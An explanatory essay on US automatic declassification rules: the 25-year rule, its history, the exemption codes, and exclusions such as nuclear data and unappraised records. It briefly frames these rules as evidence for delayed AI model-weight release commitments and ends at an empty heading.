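# Automatic declassification schedules and how exemptions weaken them

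## What automatic declassification is and how the 25-year rule began

Automatic declassification is the loss of a government record's classified status on a date fixed in advance, without any official deciding that the record is safe to release. The best-known version began in the United States in 1995. Under that rule, government records of lasting historical value are due to lose their classification after 25 years. The agencies that hold these records also have security reasons to keep them secret, so the rule offers three decades of evidence on whether a promised release date holds when the people responsible for the release would rather not make it. The same question would apply to any promise to publish an AI model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) after some years.

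### How classification works

Apart from nuclear secrets, which have their own statute, American classification rests on executive orders, which are directives that a President signs and executive agencies must follow. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, each order on classification has repealed the earlier ones, and an official who disobeys an order risks a reprimand or the loss of a job but commits no legal offence. The 25-year rule was set by an executive order, so a later President can change it by signing a new one.

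*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the current rules. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing may classify information for the first time. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods and foreign relations, and the classifier must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. Information is "Confidential" if disclosure could be expected to damage national security, "Secret" if the expected damage is serious and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave.

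The classifier must also choose a date or event, such as the close of an operation, that will end the classification. If the classifier can't identify an earlier date or event, the term is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Only the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be given a term longer than 25 years when first classified. Most people who stamp documents are quoting or summarising material that someone else classified, so they copy its term instead of setting one. If they draw on several sources, they must use the longest term among them.

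The 25-year rule applies only to permanent records, those the National Archives has judged worth keeping for ever. Agencies destroy temporary records on a schedule, and Obama's order ties the classification of these records to their destruction date. David (2007) points out that the rule also excludes records nobody has yet appraised, however old they are, in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, the most detailed early study of the programme.

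Declassification is an "authorized change in the status of information", according to the definition that the Federal Register (1995) printed with Bill Clinton's order. Before researchers can request the records, someone must still mark them as declassified, and archivists must take them in, arrange and describe them, and remove whatever the law protects on other grounds, such as personal privacy. The resulting backlog can be large. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, Kosar's (2009) history for the Congressional Research Service, reports that Obama told agencies to make a 400-million-page backlog available to the public by the end of 2013. Dayton Codebreakers' *The Story Declassified, 1995* also mentions 400 million pages awaiting processing at the National Archives, with too few staff to handle them, but it looks like a reposted press report from about 2006 and is weak evidence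 on its own.

### Release schedules before 1995

Decades before the 25-year rule, Harry Truman asked classifiers in 1951 to note a release date "wherever practicable", and Dwight Eisenhower kept that request. The first real schedule came when Kennedy (1961), in *Executive Order 10964*, sorted classified material into four groups. Group 1 covered intelligence, cryptography, foreign governments' information and anything under statutes like the Atomic Energy Act, and it was never automatically downgraded or declassified. Group 2 was "extremely sensitive" material that an agency head exempted item by item. Group 3 dropped one classification level every 12 years until it reached the lowest, where it stayed. Everything else went into Group 4, which dropped a level every three years and was declassified after 12. The Atomic Energy Commission objected even to this schedule, although it exempted the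 commission's nuclear secrets. The objections are in a folder of memoranda, JFK Library's *Automatic downgrading and declassification of sensitive information, 1961-1963*.

A document could stay classified after such a date passed. David reproduces the title page of an April 1963 Defense Department study of high-frequency radio needs in the Pacific. The study was due for declassification in 1975, which matches the 12 years of Group 4, but nobody declassified it then. David thinks it would have stayed classified indefinitely without the 1995 rule.

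In 1972 Nixon's *Executive Order 11652* shortened the terms and set up the General Declassification Schedule. Top Secret material was downgraded to Secret after two full calendar years and to Confidential after four, then declassified after ten. Secret material was declassified after eight years and Confidential material after six. An official with authority to classify documents Top Secret could exempt a document on any of four grounds. One ground covered a system, plan, installation or "specific foreign relations matter" whose protection was essential to national security, which was broad enough to include nearly anything important.

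Nixon's order also contained a provision similar to the later 25-year rule. Anything classified after the order took effect would open automatically at 30 years unless the head of the department personally determined in writing that it needed to stay classified longer. Older papers did not open automatically, and the Archivist had to review them. Jimmy Carter replaced the order six years later, before the 30-year clause could open any documents.

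In his *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information*, Carter (1978) complained that the government classified too much, too highly "and for too long." *Executive Order 12065* (Carter, 1978) cut the ordinary classification term to six years. Agency heads and officials with Top Secret authority could classify information for up to 20 years, or 30 if it came from foreign governments, and in those cases they could set a date for review instead of a date for release. Permanent records came up for review at 20 years. Each agency was to list the categories that needed individual review, and everything else would be declassified automatically. Carter gave agencies ten years to get this running, but they had less than four.

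Ronald Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) brought back open-ended secrecy. Information stayed classified "as long as required by national security considerations", and a classifier who could not set a declassification date wrote "Originating Agency's Determination Required" instead. Dates set under earlier orders remained valid unless an official extended them, for individual documents or whole categories. Reagan signed the order in April 1982, months before the first Top Secret papers under Nixon's schedule, those of 1972, were due for declassification at the end of the year.

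Reagan's order also ended the requirement that agencies run their own systematic reviews, and output fell. Using the government's annual reports, David counts over 100 million pages declassified from 1980 to 1982, or more than 30 million a year, and fewer in total over the fourteen years he gives for Reagan's order, or about 7 million a year. He attributes the record of all the orders before 1995 to their being essentially voluntary, full of exceptions and unevenly carried out. The page counts fit that explanation, since output was high only in the period when every agency had a duty to review.

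### Clinton's order of 1995

Clinton began reviewing the Reagan rules within months of taking office. According to Kosar's history, the task force started work in April 1993 and seven months later sent the White House a draft, which intelligence and defence officials strongly opposed. Money was part of the argument for change. Congress's auditors had found that spending directly on classified information across government exceeded $350 million in 1992, with only $6 million of it going to declassification.

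Steven Garfinkel and his staff at the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, did most of the drafting. Garfinkel had talked since 1992 of a "drop dead" date, an age at which everything would open. He favoured 40 years, as FAS (2021) recounts, because reviewers of material that old were already declassifying "far more than 99 percent of it". At that age a review costs a great deal and protects almost nothing. The first draft of the order set the date at 40 years, but openness advocates said that was too long, and the order Clinton signed in April 1995 set it at 25. The shorter term presumably meant that agencies would want to contest the release of more pages.

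Under section 3.4(a) of Clinton's order, all classified information in permanent records more than 25 years old would lose its classification within five years, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". After that, other permanent records would follow as they reached 25. An agency could exempt specific information on nine grounds, but it had to describe the information, explain why it needed protection and, except for human sources, set an end date for the exemption. An interagency panel could reject an exemption. Agencies also had to file plans for declassifying at least 15 percent of the affected records in the first year, with similar commitments for each later year.

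Garfinkel told the Justice Department that the burden had "shifted 180°". Under the older orders, an agency had to pay someone to read a page before opening it, so an agency that spent nothing kept its secrets from the public. "Now," he said, "if an agency does nothing, information will be declassified." To keep a page closed past the date, the agency would have to find it, read it, match it to an exemption and file the claim in time. Anyone in the agency who feared the release of a particular file therefore had a new reason to ask for reviewers and a budget. David calls this "a real incentive" to review.

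In *Statement on Signing the Executive Order on Classified National Security Information*, President Clinton (1995) promised large-scale declassification that would not depend on line-by-line review, and expected hundreds of millions of pages to be declassified automatically. Both were possible only if agencies were willing to review the riskiest files closely, sample others and release the bulk. David finds that they were not, and that virtually every agency reviewed everything line by line from the start, whatever its classification level or age. Officials would understandably prefer this, since they could be identified as having released a secret but would not be embarrassed by keeping a page closed needlessly.

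The threat of automatic declassification did lead agencies to review their records. Some started quickly, partly because, according to David, nothing guaranteed them an extension. Many others started late, and when most agencies saw that they would not finish by April 2000, the White House postponed the deadline for the first of several times. It is hard to establish how much of this the drafters foresaw. David found little on the background of the order, and nobody made a transcript of the public hearings that preceded it. The surviving evidence of the drafters' reasoning is mostly Garfinkel's remarks and Clinton's statement.

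FAS has called the 1995 rule "a dramatic break with past practice". That is fair, although Nixon's and Carter's orders had also made release the default. Nixon's default applied only to future documents, after 30 years. Carter's covered old documents, but each agency drew up its own list of exemptions. Clinton applied the default to all existing old permanent records, set the date five years away, and made agencies justify their exceptions to someone outside.

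### One memo under the current rule

Obama's order keeps the default in section 3.3(a), including a small change that George W. Bush made in 2003 to how the date is calculated. If a State Department officer wrote a Secret memo on 14 March 2001 and left the declassification line blank, the memo would not stay classified forever, because Obama's order bars indefinite classification and applies the general rule to documents without instructions.

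The rule then requires that the memo be more than 25 years old and have permanent historical value. Suppose the National Archives has rated the officer's files permanent. The memo turned 25 on 14 March 2026, and under the 1995 wording, which counted from the date of classification, it would have been declassified no later than that day. The current text sets the date at 31 December of the year that is 25 years after the date of origin, which for this 2001 memo is 31 December 2026. Memos from January and December 2001 are therefore declassified on the same day. If the officer had forgotten to date the page, the date of original classification would have been used instead.

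The department could stop this if the memo fell under one of the nine exemptions, but it had to plan ahead. Under the implementing regulation, which CustomsMobile last checked for updates in February 2026, an agency may propose an exemption no earlier than five years and no later than one year before the declassification date. For this memo, the window ran from the end of 2021 to the end of 2025. A reviewer can presumably still withhold the memo this autumn on a ground the panel has already approved, but it is too late to propose a new one.

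The text does not excuse agencies that are short of staff. Several agencies asked for more time in 2020 because the pandemic had cut into their reviewing, but ISOO director Mark Bradley replied that neither law nor policy gave any basis for deferring the deadline (Aftergood, 2020, *2020 Declassification Deadline Remains in Force*). If nobody at the State Department reviews the memo before the new year, it is declassified automatically, but a historian cannot read it until an archivist has processed the files.

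## Exemptions by subject and by whole file series

The State Department could have kept that 2001 memo closed only under one of the nine exemptions in section 3.3(b) of Obama's order. Reviewers refer to them by the codes 25X1 to 25X9. An agency may use a code only after the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a committee of officials from several departments, approves it for that agency.

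The table summarizes each exemption and shows how many agencies may use it at 25, 50 and 75 years. The counts come from the lists in an August notice from ISOO (2026) and treat bodies such as the FBI and the U.S. Mint as separate agencies. They exclude the two special 50-year markings for human sources and weapon designs.

| Code | Release would | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
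| X1 | reveal an intelligence source or a tie to a foreign service, or impair an intelligence method | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| X2 | help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| X3 | impair American code-making or code-breaking | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| X4 | impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| X5 | reveal a war plan still in effect, or older parts that survive in one | 15 | 13 | 2 |
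| X6 | seriously harm relations with a foreign government or current diplomacy | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| X7 | impair the current ability to protect the President and others | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| X8 | seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current vulnerabilities | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| X9 | violate a statute, treaty or international agreement | 21 | 10 | 2 |

The test for exempting a document from automatic declassification is stricter than the one for classifying it in the first place. A classifier has to find that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to do damage, so a plausible worry is enough. To exempt the document after 25 years, the agency is supposed to have evidence that its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" have one of the nine effects.

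How much that evidence has to show depends on the exemption. Some exemptions more or less expire on their own. A war plan qualifies only if it is still in effect or if parts of it survive in a plan that is. Weapon technology has to be state of the art, and information about guarding the President has to bear on how agents protect people now. An agency would have trouble applying any of these to an ordinary file from the 1970s.

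25X1 is much looser. It covers intelligence methods that are in use or "available for use", and few spying methods ever become unavailable, since an agency can still steam open a letter, for example. It also covers the mere existence of a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, however long ago the relationship ended. 25X3 has no time limit either, and the agency only has to show that release would "impair" cryptologic activities, not seriously impair them. 25X6 does require serious harm, but that harm would come from a foreign government's reaction, and the agency that wants to withhold the document also predicts the reaction.

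25X8 is the most widely held exemption, with 30 of the 32 agencies on the list holding it. A vulnerability has to be current to qualify, but one in a building or vault can stay current for a long time, and the Mint holds this exemption even at 75 years.

25X9 is probably the broadest exemption, because its scope depends on laws outside the order. If a statute forbids automatic declassification of some kind of information, an agency can exempt that information however old or harmless it is. The FBI once used the 1995 version of this exemption to exempt all its records.

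### Getting an exemption approved

An agency can ask for an exemption by identifying particular information in particular records, submitting a declassification guide, or requesting one for a whole file series. A declassification guide lists, item by item, what reviewers should release and what they should withhold.

Agencies usually exempt information through declassification guides. Under the implementing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), approved guides are the "sole basis" for exempting specific information, and agencies may not use them to exempt general categories. If an agency has no approved guide, every record that reaches its automatic declassification date can be declassified. According to ISOO (2008), only agencies with approved guides could exempt anything at the end of 2006 and 2007, and only within the exact wording of the guide. *Can We Finally See Those Records?*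 (David, 2013), an update of an earlier study, describes guides as a way to add categories beyond the nine exemption categories. Agencies now seem to have less freedom to do so, since the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* requires them to tie each item to one of the nine.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, is the newest agency on the list. It has existed since 2005, so its oldest permanent records will reach the deadline on 31 December 2030. The window for proposing to exempt them runs from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029.

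Within that window, the agency head or a designated senior official sends the proposal to the director of ISOO, who serves as the panel's executive secretary. As under Clinton's order, each item needs a description, a justification and an end point, which may be a date or a "specific and independently verifiable event". The retirement of the last aircraft of a given type would presumably qualify because an outsider could confirm it, but "when no longer sensitive" would not.

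The panel's staff, supplied by ISOO, then works with the agency on the draft. According to the National Archives, this continues until the guide meets the standard or the agency "will amend the guide no further". The draft then goes to the members' liaisons, and then to the members for a decision. A White House (1998) release named members from the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Security Council, an intelligence coordination office and the National Archives. Most of them worked for institutions with their own secrets to protect, so agencies are largely checked by their peers.

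The panel can approve the proposal, refuse it, or order an earlier date than the agency wanted. It approved five exemptions for ODNI (X1, X3, X4, X6 and X8) in a guide dated 19 May 2026, more than four years before any ODNI record could be declassified automatically.

If ODNI had lost, its director could have appealed to the President through the National Security Advisor. An exemption has no force until the panel approves it, and if the declassification date arrives first, the records are declassified. But once an agency appeals a refusal, the information stays classified while the appeal is pending. Elsewhere in the order, Obama called for "a prompt decision", for instance when an agency contests a ruling by ISOO's director that it has classified something improperly. The clause on exemption appeals doesn't include those words or any time limit, so a President who never answered would in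 effect have granted the exemption.

Approved guides can also stay in force after the reasons for them have lapsed. The National Archives tells agencies to review and update them at least every five years. Of the 31 guides listed as current in ISOO's 2026 notice, 22 date from January 2020 or earlier, including those of the CIA, the Navy and the State Department. An agency may have reviewed its guide and found nothing to change, but its reviewers are still applying judgments about damage that the panel last approved in 2018 or 2019. An agency that neither reviews nor updates its guide keeps all its exemptions.

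### The limits at 50 and 75 years

Clinton's order set no general limit on how long exempt records could stay classified. Obama's order added one, under which records that an agency exempts at 25 years, individually or as a file series, lose their classification by the end of the fiftieth year after their origin.

Two whole categories of information are exempt from the 50-year limit: the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. For anything else, the case must be "extraordinary", and the agency must submit a new proposal within five years of the declassification date and get the panel's approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, intelligence agencies should also attach a statement of support from the Director of National Intelligence, and Defense Department bodies should attach one from the Secretary of Defense. ISOO gave agencies until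 31 December 2011 to file their first requests, a year before the limit took effect.

At 75 years, even weapon designs and the names of sources are declassified, unless the agency proposes to exempt specific information and the panel formally agrees. The panel then sets another date. The order sets no limit after that date, so in principle an agency could keep a document closed for a century. Records from 1976 reach 50 years on 31 December 2026, and records from 1951 reach 75.

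In August 2026, 32 agencies and components held exemptions at 25 years. At 50 years, 28 of them held at least one of the numbered exemptions, and the Justice Department held only the marking for human sources. Seven held exemptions at 75 years: the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Secret Service, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Mint. ISOO (2024) listed six agencies at 75 years, and the Joint Staff was not among them.

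The word "extraordinary" is hard to reconcile with 28 agencies out of 32. ISOO says the criteria become more restrictive at each stage, and the number of exemptions does fall: the table's columns add up to 197 permissions at 25 years, 92 at 50 and 18 at 75. But a permission might cover one paragraph in a guide or millions of pages, and the notice doesn't show which. At 50 years, the seven regional and functional military commands on the list, such as Central Command, each hold only the war-plan exemption and the two special markings, which looks like a narrow use.

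Exemption lists can also grow simply because an agency's records get older. The CIA had only 25-year and 50-year exemptions when ISOO (2013) published its list, and it now has three at 75 years. The agency dates from 1947, so in 2013 it had few records near 75 years old and little reason to request exemptions for them.

### One word can close a document

The exemptions apply to information, but reviewers mostly decide document by document. Under pass/fail review, a single exempt word keeps the entire document closed. Agencies may instead black out the exempt words and release the rest. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages this, "especially" where the secret part is small, but doesn't require it. David found that every agency except the CIA used pass/fail review.

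One of his examples is a September 1960 report by an interagency intelligence committee on guided missiles. The report contains Sensitive Compartmented Information, meaning intelligence that only people cleared for a particular code-named programme may read. The code words, which are still secret, appear at the top and bottom of each page. The CIA blacked them out and released the report in 2011. A pass/fail reviewer would have had to withhold the entire report because of those code words, even if the rest was harmless.

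The National Declassification Center, which runs joint reviews at the National Archives, uses pass/fail review. It told David that its backlog included 4.5 million pages with this kind of compartmented intelligence, none of which it could declassify. David blames pass/fail review. He is probably right about many of the pages, but some must also contain secrets in the text, and nobody has published a test of redaction on the same pages.

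Mandatory reviews, in which anyone may ask an agency to review a particular document, allow a rough comparison because the agency has to redact instead of withholding everything. ISOO's *2000 Annual Report* counts 32,584 pages that agencies declassified in full after such requests, 57,901 that they declassified in part, and 4,465 that they kept closed, so 95 percent opened at least partly. If the same reviewers had made the same judgments under pass/fail, the 61 percent that opened in part would have stayed closed, and the share withheld would have risen from 5 percent to 66. Requesters choose documents they expect to be interesting, so the figures for an average box of records would differ, but the gap is very large.

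Agencies use pass/fail review because it is faster. A reviewer can stop at the first exempt word, which saves a great deal of labour when hundreds of millions of pages are waiting. Anyone who wants a document that failed then has to file a request describing it well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult for a person who has never seen it.

A redacted document may not be useful. In 2006 the CIA released its 1968 annual report to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers on intelligence, but blacked out parts of the table of contents along with the matching chapters.

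### Closing a whole file series

A file series exemption doesn't require anyone to open the folders, which even a pass/fail reviewer has to do. A file series is a set of records that an office keeps together, such as the minutes of one committee over many years. An agency may ask to exempt the series if the information in it "almost invariably" falls under one or more of the nine exemptions. Obama's order puts no percentage on "almost invariably".

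The National Archives calls a file series exemption "a delay", not an exemption from declassification. The agency has to describe the entire series, not only its sensitive part, estimate its volume in cubic feet, and explain how it concluded that nearly all the records were exempt. It also has to name a release date within 50 years of the records' origin, unless the series identifies human sources or key weapon designs. The exemption does not cover copies filed elsewhere, and the public can still request individual documents from the series.

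Within an exempt series, however, files stay closed unless someone pays to review them, as was the case before 1995. One explanation can cover millions of pages, and the harmless ones also stay closed until the new declassification date, at no further cost to the agency.

In June 1997 the National Security Adviser asked ISOO to examine the first large batch of file series that agencies had proposed to exempt. ISOO (1998) reported that six agencies withdrew proposals as a result. David dates the approvals to 1998, while ISOO's report for 2000 gives 9 March 1999. Ten agencies received exemptions, ranging from 65,000 pages for the National Security Council (15 percent of its records under the 25-year rule) to 94.5 million pages for the CIA (60 percent). David puts the total for all agencies at 309 million pages, so the CIA accounted for almost a third.

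Most of the file series whose terms are known were exempt for 50 years from their date of origin. In late 2004, David requested the lists of exempt series from eight of the ten agencies. The CIA refused to declassify any part of its list, and the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense never answered. He could identify the series for only five agencies.

Since 2009 the panel, rather than the President, has approved these exemptions. David found that ten agencies held them in 2012, though not exactly the same ten, and that the names of the series and the number of pages were not public.

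### The FBI's agreement

The largest exemption came before these. In October 1995, the month Clinton's order took effect, the directors of ISOO and the FBI signed an agreement that permanently exempted all the bureau's records from automatic declassification. According to David, the stated ground was that release would "almost invariably violate the Privacy Act of 1974", which restricts what agencies may disclose about individuals.

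The public did not learn of it for almost three years. James Lesar, a Washington lawyer, found out in June 1998 while suing the FBI for records, and *The Washington Post* then obtained the text through its own request. *FOI requesters learn FBI won 'bye' from declassification order* (1998), a bulletin of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), reports both events. It also describes a memorandum of the same month in which Attorney General Janet Reno made the privacy argument to the President.

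FBI officials defended the exemption on practical grounds, the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Exempt From Order to Declassify* (1998) reported. They said the bureau had 6.5 million cubic feet of files in which classified and unclassified papers were mixed, often without any classification label. Reviewers could not pull out the secret documents without reading everything, including old records of stolen cars and bank robberies. The newspaper's editorial *FBI and CIA* (1998) objected that the immunity had "no cutoff date". A later letter to the paper defending the bureau, *Clinton's Order on Declassification* (1998), argued that it would have been irresponsible to declassify all the FBI's 25-year-old information without review.

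The privacy argument was weaker than it sounded, because the FBI could have let its old files lose their classification and left archivists to remove the private details before release, as they do with other declassified papers. The point about unlabelled files was better, but it concerned the burden of review and was not evidence that the files held many secrets.

In November 2006, weeks before the first automatic declassification, the FBI said that it no longer relied on the agreement. It had done a preliminary review of its permanent records from before 1982 and found a blanket exemption unnecessary. David adds that the bureau had apparently also received a much narrower file series exemption that year. Shane (2006), in *U.S. to declassify secrets aged 25 and older* for *The New York Times*, listed the FBI's Cold War files on suspected Communist sympathisers among the records about to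 open.

### How much secrecy the agencies can justify

The agencies' best case concerns people and weapons. A man who began spying for the United States at 25 in 1976 would be 75 now, possibly still living in the country he betrayed, and his children could suffer even after his death. Potential recruits also have an interest in how the government treats old sources, since an agency that exposes them after 25 years will find new ones harder to persuade. Weapon designs age slowly for a different reason. A chemical or biological weapon that worked in 1955 still works, and the information would be an advance for a group that has no such weapon, however outdated it looks to the country that designed it. (Most nuclear weapon designs fall under a separate statute that the 25-year rule does not touch.)

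Critics of the programme mostly don't dispute this, and the arguments justify treating these two subjects specially at 50 years, but they justify far less of the rest. Garfinkel estimated that reviewers were opening well over 99 percent of 40-year-old material, which suggests that long-lived secrets are a tiny share of old files.

The FBI episode tests a claim, made before anyone has reviewed the records, that nearly everything in a large body of them is exempt. The FBI's claim lasted eleven years, the first three in secret, and the bureau gave it up after looking at the files. The episode doesn't test whether a source's name is still dangerous after 30 years, because the bureau based its claim on privacy law and the state of its filing. The bureau kept narrower protection, and today it holds six of the nine exemptions at 25 years and three at 50, besides the markings for human sources and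 weapon designs.

This is good evidence against closing a whole collection just because some of it is sensitive, but it is only one case, and the FBI's files were unusually mixed. Almost every page in a series of reports from a single spy might be exempt. The CIA's claim over 94.5 million pages may have been sounder than the FBI's, but outsiders could not check it against the files because the agency kept even the list of series secret.

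## Records the 25-year clock does not reach

Agencies had to request every exemption described so far, and someone outside the agency could refuse. Many more classified records stay closed without any request. David finds that the 25-year rule covers only a small part of the government's classified records and takes effect late for some of those. One exclusion protects real secrets about nuclear weapons, but the others are by-products of record-keeping. For example, a record may escape the rule because nobody has decided whether it is worth keeping, or because its file contains a newer page.

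### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates two categories of classified nuclear information. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate power. Formerly Restricted Data mainly concerns the armed forces' use of the weapons, including how many they have and where they store them. This information has been removed from the first category but is still classified. An executive order cannot override a statute, and Obama's order leaves both categories to the Act.

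The Atomic Energy Act sets no release date. According to David, it requires the government to keep reviewing which nuclear facts it can declassify, and the Energy Department does this, but nobody has to go back through the records that contain those facts. A 1950 memo containing Restricted Data can therefore stay closed until someone requests it.

David guesses that the Energy Department holds two or three billion such pages and that other agencies hold about another billion. These figures are very rough because he derived them from the department's estimate of 8 billion pages of records of all kinds. The Army's declassification plan of January 2006 gives more precise figures. Of 264 million pages of older permanent records, the Army expected to withhold 30 million under the exclusion for nuclear data and 25 million because its reviewers had found exempt information.

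The security case for keeping nuclear weapon designs classified is strong. The Department of Energy (1999) argued that old designs are valuable to a country or group without a bomb because such designs are simpler to build, and that official papers can confirm what a spy has only guessed.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for a list of depots that closed decades ago. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on what to release, noted in 2012 that Formerly Restricted Data is often obsolete yet extremely hard to declassify. It recommended that the Energy and Defense Departments move each item either into ordinary classified information, where the 25-year rule would apply, or back into Restricted Data.

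### The Kyl-Lott amendment

The exclusion also affects other records because reviewers do not always recognise nuclear ones. After 1995, agencies other than the Energy Department declassified some files that still contained nuclear information. The Energy Department audited about 948,000 public pages and found Restricted or Formerly Restricted Data in documents totalling about 14,890 pages. The data included test results from the late 1950s and early 1960s, the yields of particular weapons, and places where the United States had stored them. Many of the pages carried the correct nuclear markings, which the reviewers had missed or ignored.

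Some of these releases were already known in the summer of 1998, when Senator Jon Kyl proposed that officials inspect every page of the government's old permanent records before declassifying any of them. According to RCFP's *Congress suspends President's declassification order*, the Archivist of the United States, John Carlin, objected that this would "completely nullify" Clinton's order. He argued that most classified records contain no nuclear data and that searching all of them for a few misfiled documents would waste time. Ten days after Carlin's letter, the Department of Energy (1998) offered compromise wording.

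In October 1998, Congress adopted a narrower rule in *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, usually called the Kyl-Lott amendment. An agency may not declassify a record until it has checked it page by page for nuclear data, unless it has found the record "highly unlikely" to contain any, under criteria that the Energy Department and the Archivist wrote together. This exception became available 60 days after Congress received their plan, which the department submitted on 1 February 1999, so for more than five months agencies had to check every record this way before declassifying it.

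Under Clinton's order, a record was declassified on its scheduled date unless someone acted to prevent it. The amendment reversed that default for records in file series that nobody has certified. Under the text of the statute, the State Department memo of March 2001 will be declassified without review this December only if someone has certified its series. Otherwise, even if it is about fishing rights, it stays classified until a reviewer has checked it.

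Agencies could have limited the damage by certifying many series, but David finds that they certified very few, presumably out of the same caution that had led them to review everything line by line. The House and Senate members who settled the final text wrote that they did not intend to slow declassification. The amendment did slow it, and the National Archives later named the amendment as the main reason its own backlog would miss a presidential deadline.

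In 1999 Congress extended the search to records that agencies had already declassified between 1995 and 1998. *Congress Moves to Cripple Declassification* (1999), a hostile account in the Secrecy & Government Bulletin, put these at about half a billion pages and reported that Congress had provided no money for the work. It quoted a senior official who thought that "about one ten thousandth of a percent" of the material should not have been there, which would be about 500 pages. The Energy Department had already found roughly thirty times as many.

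Later checks found nuclear data on a far smaller share of pages than the first audit's 1.6 percent. The Department of Energy's twelfth report to Congress lists 574 pages with nuclear data out of about 1.28 million examined, or one in 2,200. According to FAS, the department found 115 such pages in just over 150,000 in 2005, most often concerning old storage depots. The first auditors may have started with the files most likely to contain nuclear data.

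In only one of the early cases did the department find compelling evidence that anyone had obtained and used the information. In that case, a researcher had learned that the United States deployed nuclear weapons in a certain foreign country in the early 1950s. This doesn't prove that the releases were harmless, because a foreign government that copied a bomb design in the reading room would be unlikely to announce it. But it suggests that the search could concentrate on files from offices that handled weapon designs. The law still covers all files. Congress moved the amendment within the federal code in December 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* still required the page-by-page check in July 2026.

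### The CIA's operational files

The CIA Information Act of 1984 allows the CIA's director to exempt operational files, which record how the agency conducts its intelligence work, from the Freedom of Information Act, so the agency doesn't have to search them when it receives a request. People sometimes mistake this protection for an exclusion from the 25-year rule.

Obama's order excludes the same operational files from mandatory review. But its section on automatic declassification has no such exception, and another clause bars agencies from excluding information from the process "based solely on the type of document or record in which it is found." An operational file that is a permanent record therefore comes due for declassification at 25 years like any other. The CIA has to use an exemption to keep it closed, and the one for intelligence sources and methods would cover much of what these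 files contain.

Outsiders can request a review of an ordinary exempt document and appeal a refusal to the interagency panel, sometimes successfully. Once the CIA has claimed the exemption for an operational file, however, no outsider can start that process, so the CIA's judgment normally stands until the file is 50 years old, unless the agency reviews it again on its own.

There is a good reason for this. A search would expose the names of agents to clerks and lawyers who have no other need to see them, and would usually end in a refusal anyway. But it also means outsiders can't find out how often the CIA has over-claimed.

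### Records that nobody has appraised

The rule covers only permanent records, and deciding which records are permanent is called appraisal. Agencies draw up schedules that set how long they will keep each type of record, and the National Archives approves them. About 8 percent of all classified records are appraised as permanent, according to David, who takes the figure from a 2007 report by the Public Interest Declassification Board.

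No inventory of classified records exists, and the few places with actual figures look very different. In 2007 the Federal Records Center at Suitland, Maryland, a warehouse where agencies store files they no longer use every day, held about 1.62 billion classified pages. David broke them down from the centre's own list:

| Appraisal status at Suitland | Classified pages |
|---|---|
| Permanent | slightly over 1 billion |
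| Temporary | 393 million |
| Pending reappraisal | 164 million |
| Unappraised | 61 million |

More than 60 percent of these pages were permanent. At the CIA's own records centre in 2002, about 44 percent of all records by volume, classified or not, were permanent. The 8 percent estimate could still be right for the whole government if most classified paper is routine and agencies destroy it without sending it to storage.

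Excluding temporary records makes sense because there is little benefit in reviewing pages that an agency is about to destroy. But under Obama's order, a temporary record that the agency keeps past its destruction date stays classified for the extra time.

Excluding the 225 million pages that were unappraised or pending reappraisal from the 25-year rule is harder to defend, because some of them will turn out to be permanent. The Navy sent a set of Secret guided missile records, the newest from 1951, to storage in 1956 and proposed destroying them the next year. Nobody destroyed them, and half a century later they were still awaiting reappraisal. Once the Archives appraises such records as permanent, the agency gets another five years before automatic declassification. If the Archives had made that decision in 2010, the missile records would have reached automatic declassification in 2015,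 when the newest was 64 years old.

A record can also fall under two exclusions at once. The files of the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971 have been at Suitland since 1976, and as of 2013 nobody had appraised them. Even after an appraisal, the 25-year clock would have applied only to the files without nuclear data.

David gives no example of an agency leaving records unappraised to keep them secret, and neglect is enough to explain why they remain unappraised. No official has to sign anything to leave them that way, and no panel sees them. In 2012 a White House directive required agencies to report their unappraised records by the end of 2013 and to propose schedules for all their existing paper records by the end of 2016.

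### Declassified records that agencies keep

The same schedules also set when permanent records move to the National Archives, where the public can read them. Every schedule for permanent classified records that David knew of in 2007 kept them with the agency for at least 30 years. The period was 40 years for the papers of senior officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 50 years for many FBI files, and 50 years for everything at the CIA and the NSA.

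The Top Secret files of Melvin Laird, Nixon's first Defense Secretary, date from 1969 to 1973. They came up for automatic declassification at the end of 2006, but the Defense Department didn't have to send them to the Archives until 2014. Secrecy could not have been the reason for keeping the declassified pages during those years. The department doesn't seem to have needed the files at hand either, since they were already in the Suitland warehouse.

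Some agencies keep records even longer than their schedules allow. David reports that in 2011 only 51 percent of agencies with non-electronic records due for transfer sent any, and only 31 percent of those with electronic records due did. He writes that the Archives has no authority to compel them. Obama's order does let the Archivist require the transfer of classified records "when necessary to comply with the provisions of the Federal Records Act", but a file still inside its 40-year period is presumably not overdue under that Act, and the clause carries no penalty. The order also calls for agencies to arrange their records, "to the extent practicable", so that the public can see them once they are declassified. The CIA was the only agency David knew to have done so. It put declassified records on a public database at the Archives decades before its schedule required a transfer.

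### Files dated by their newest page

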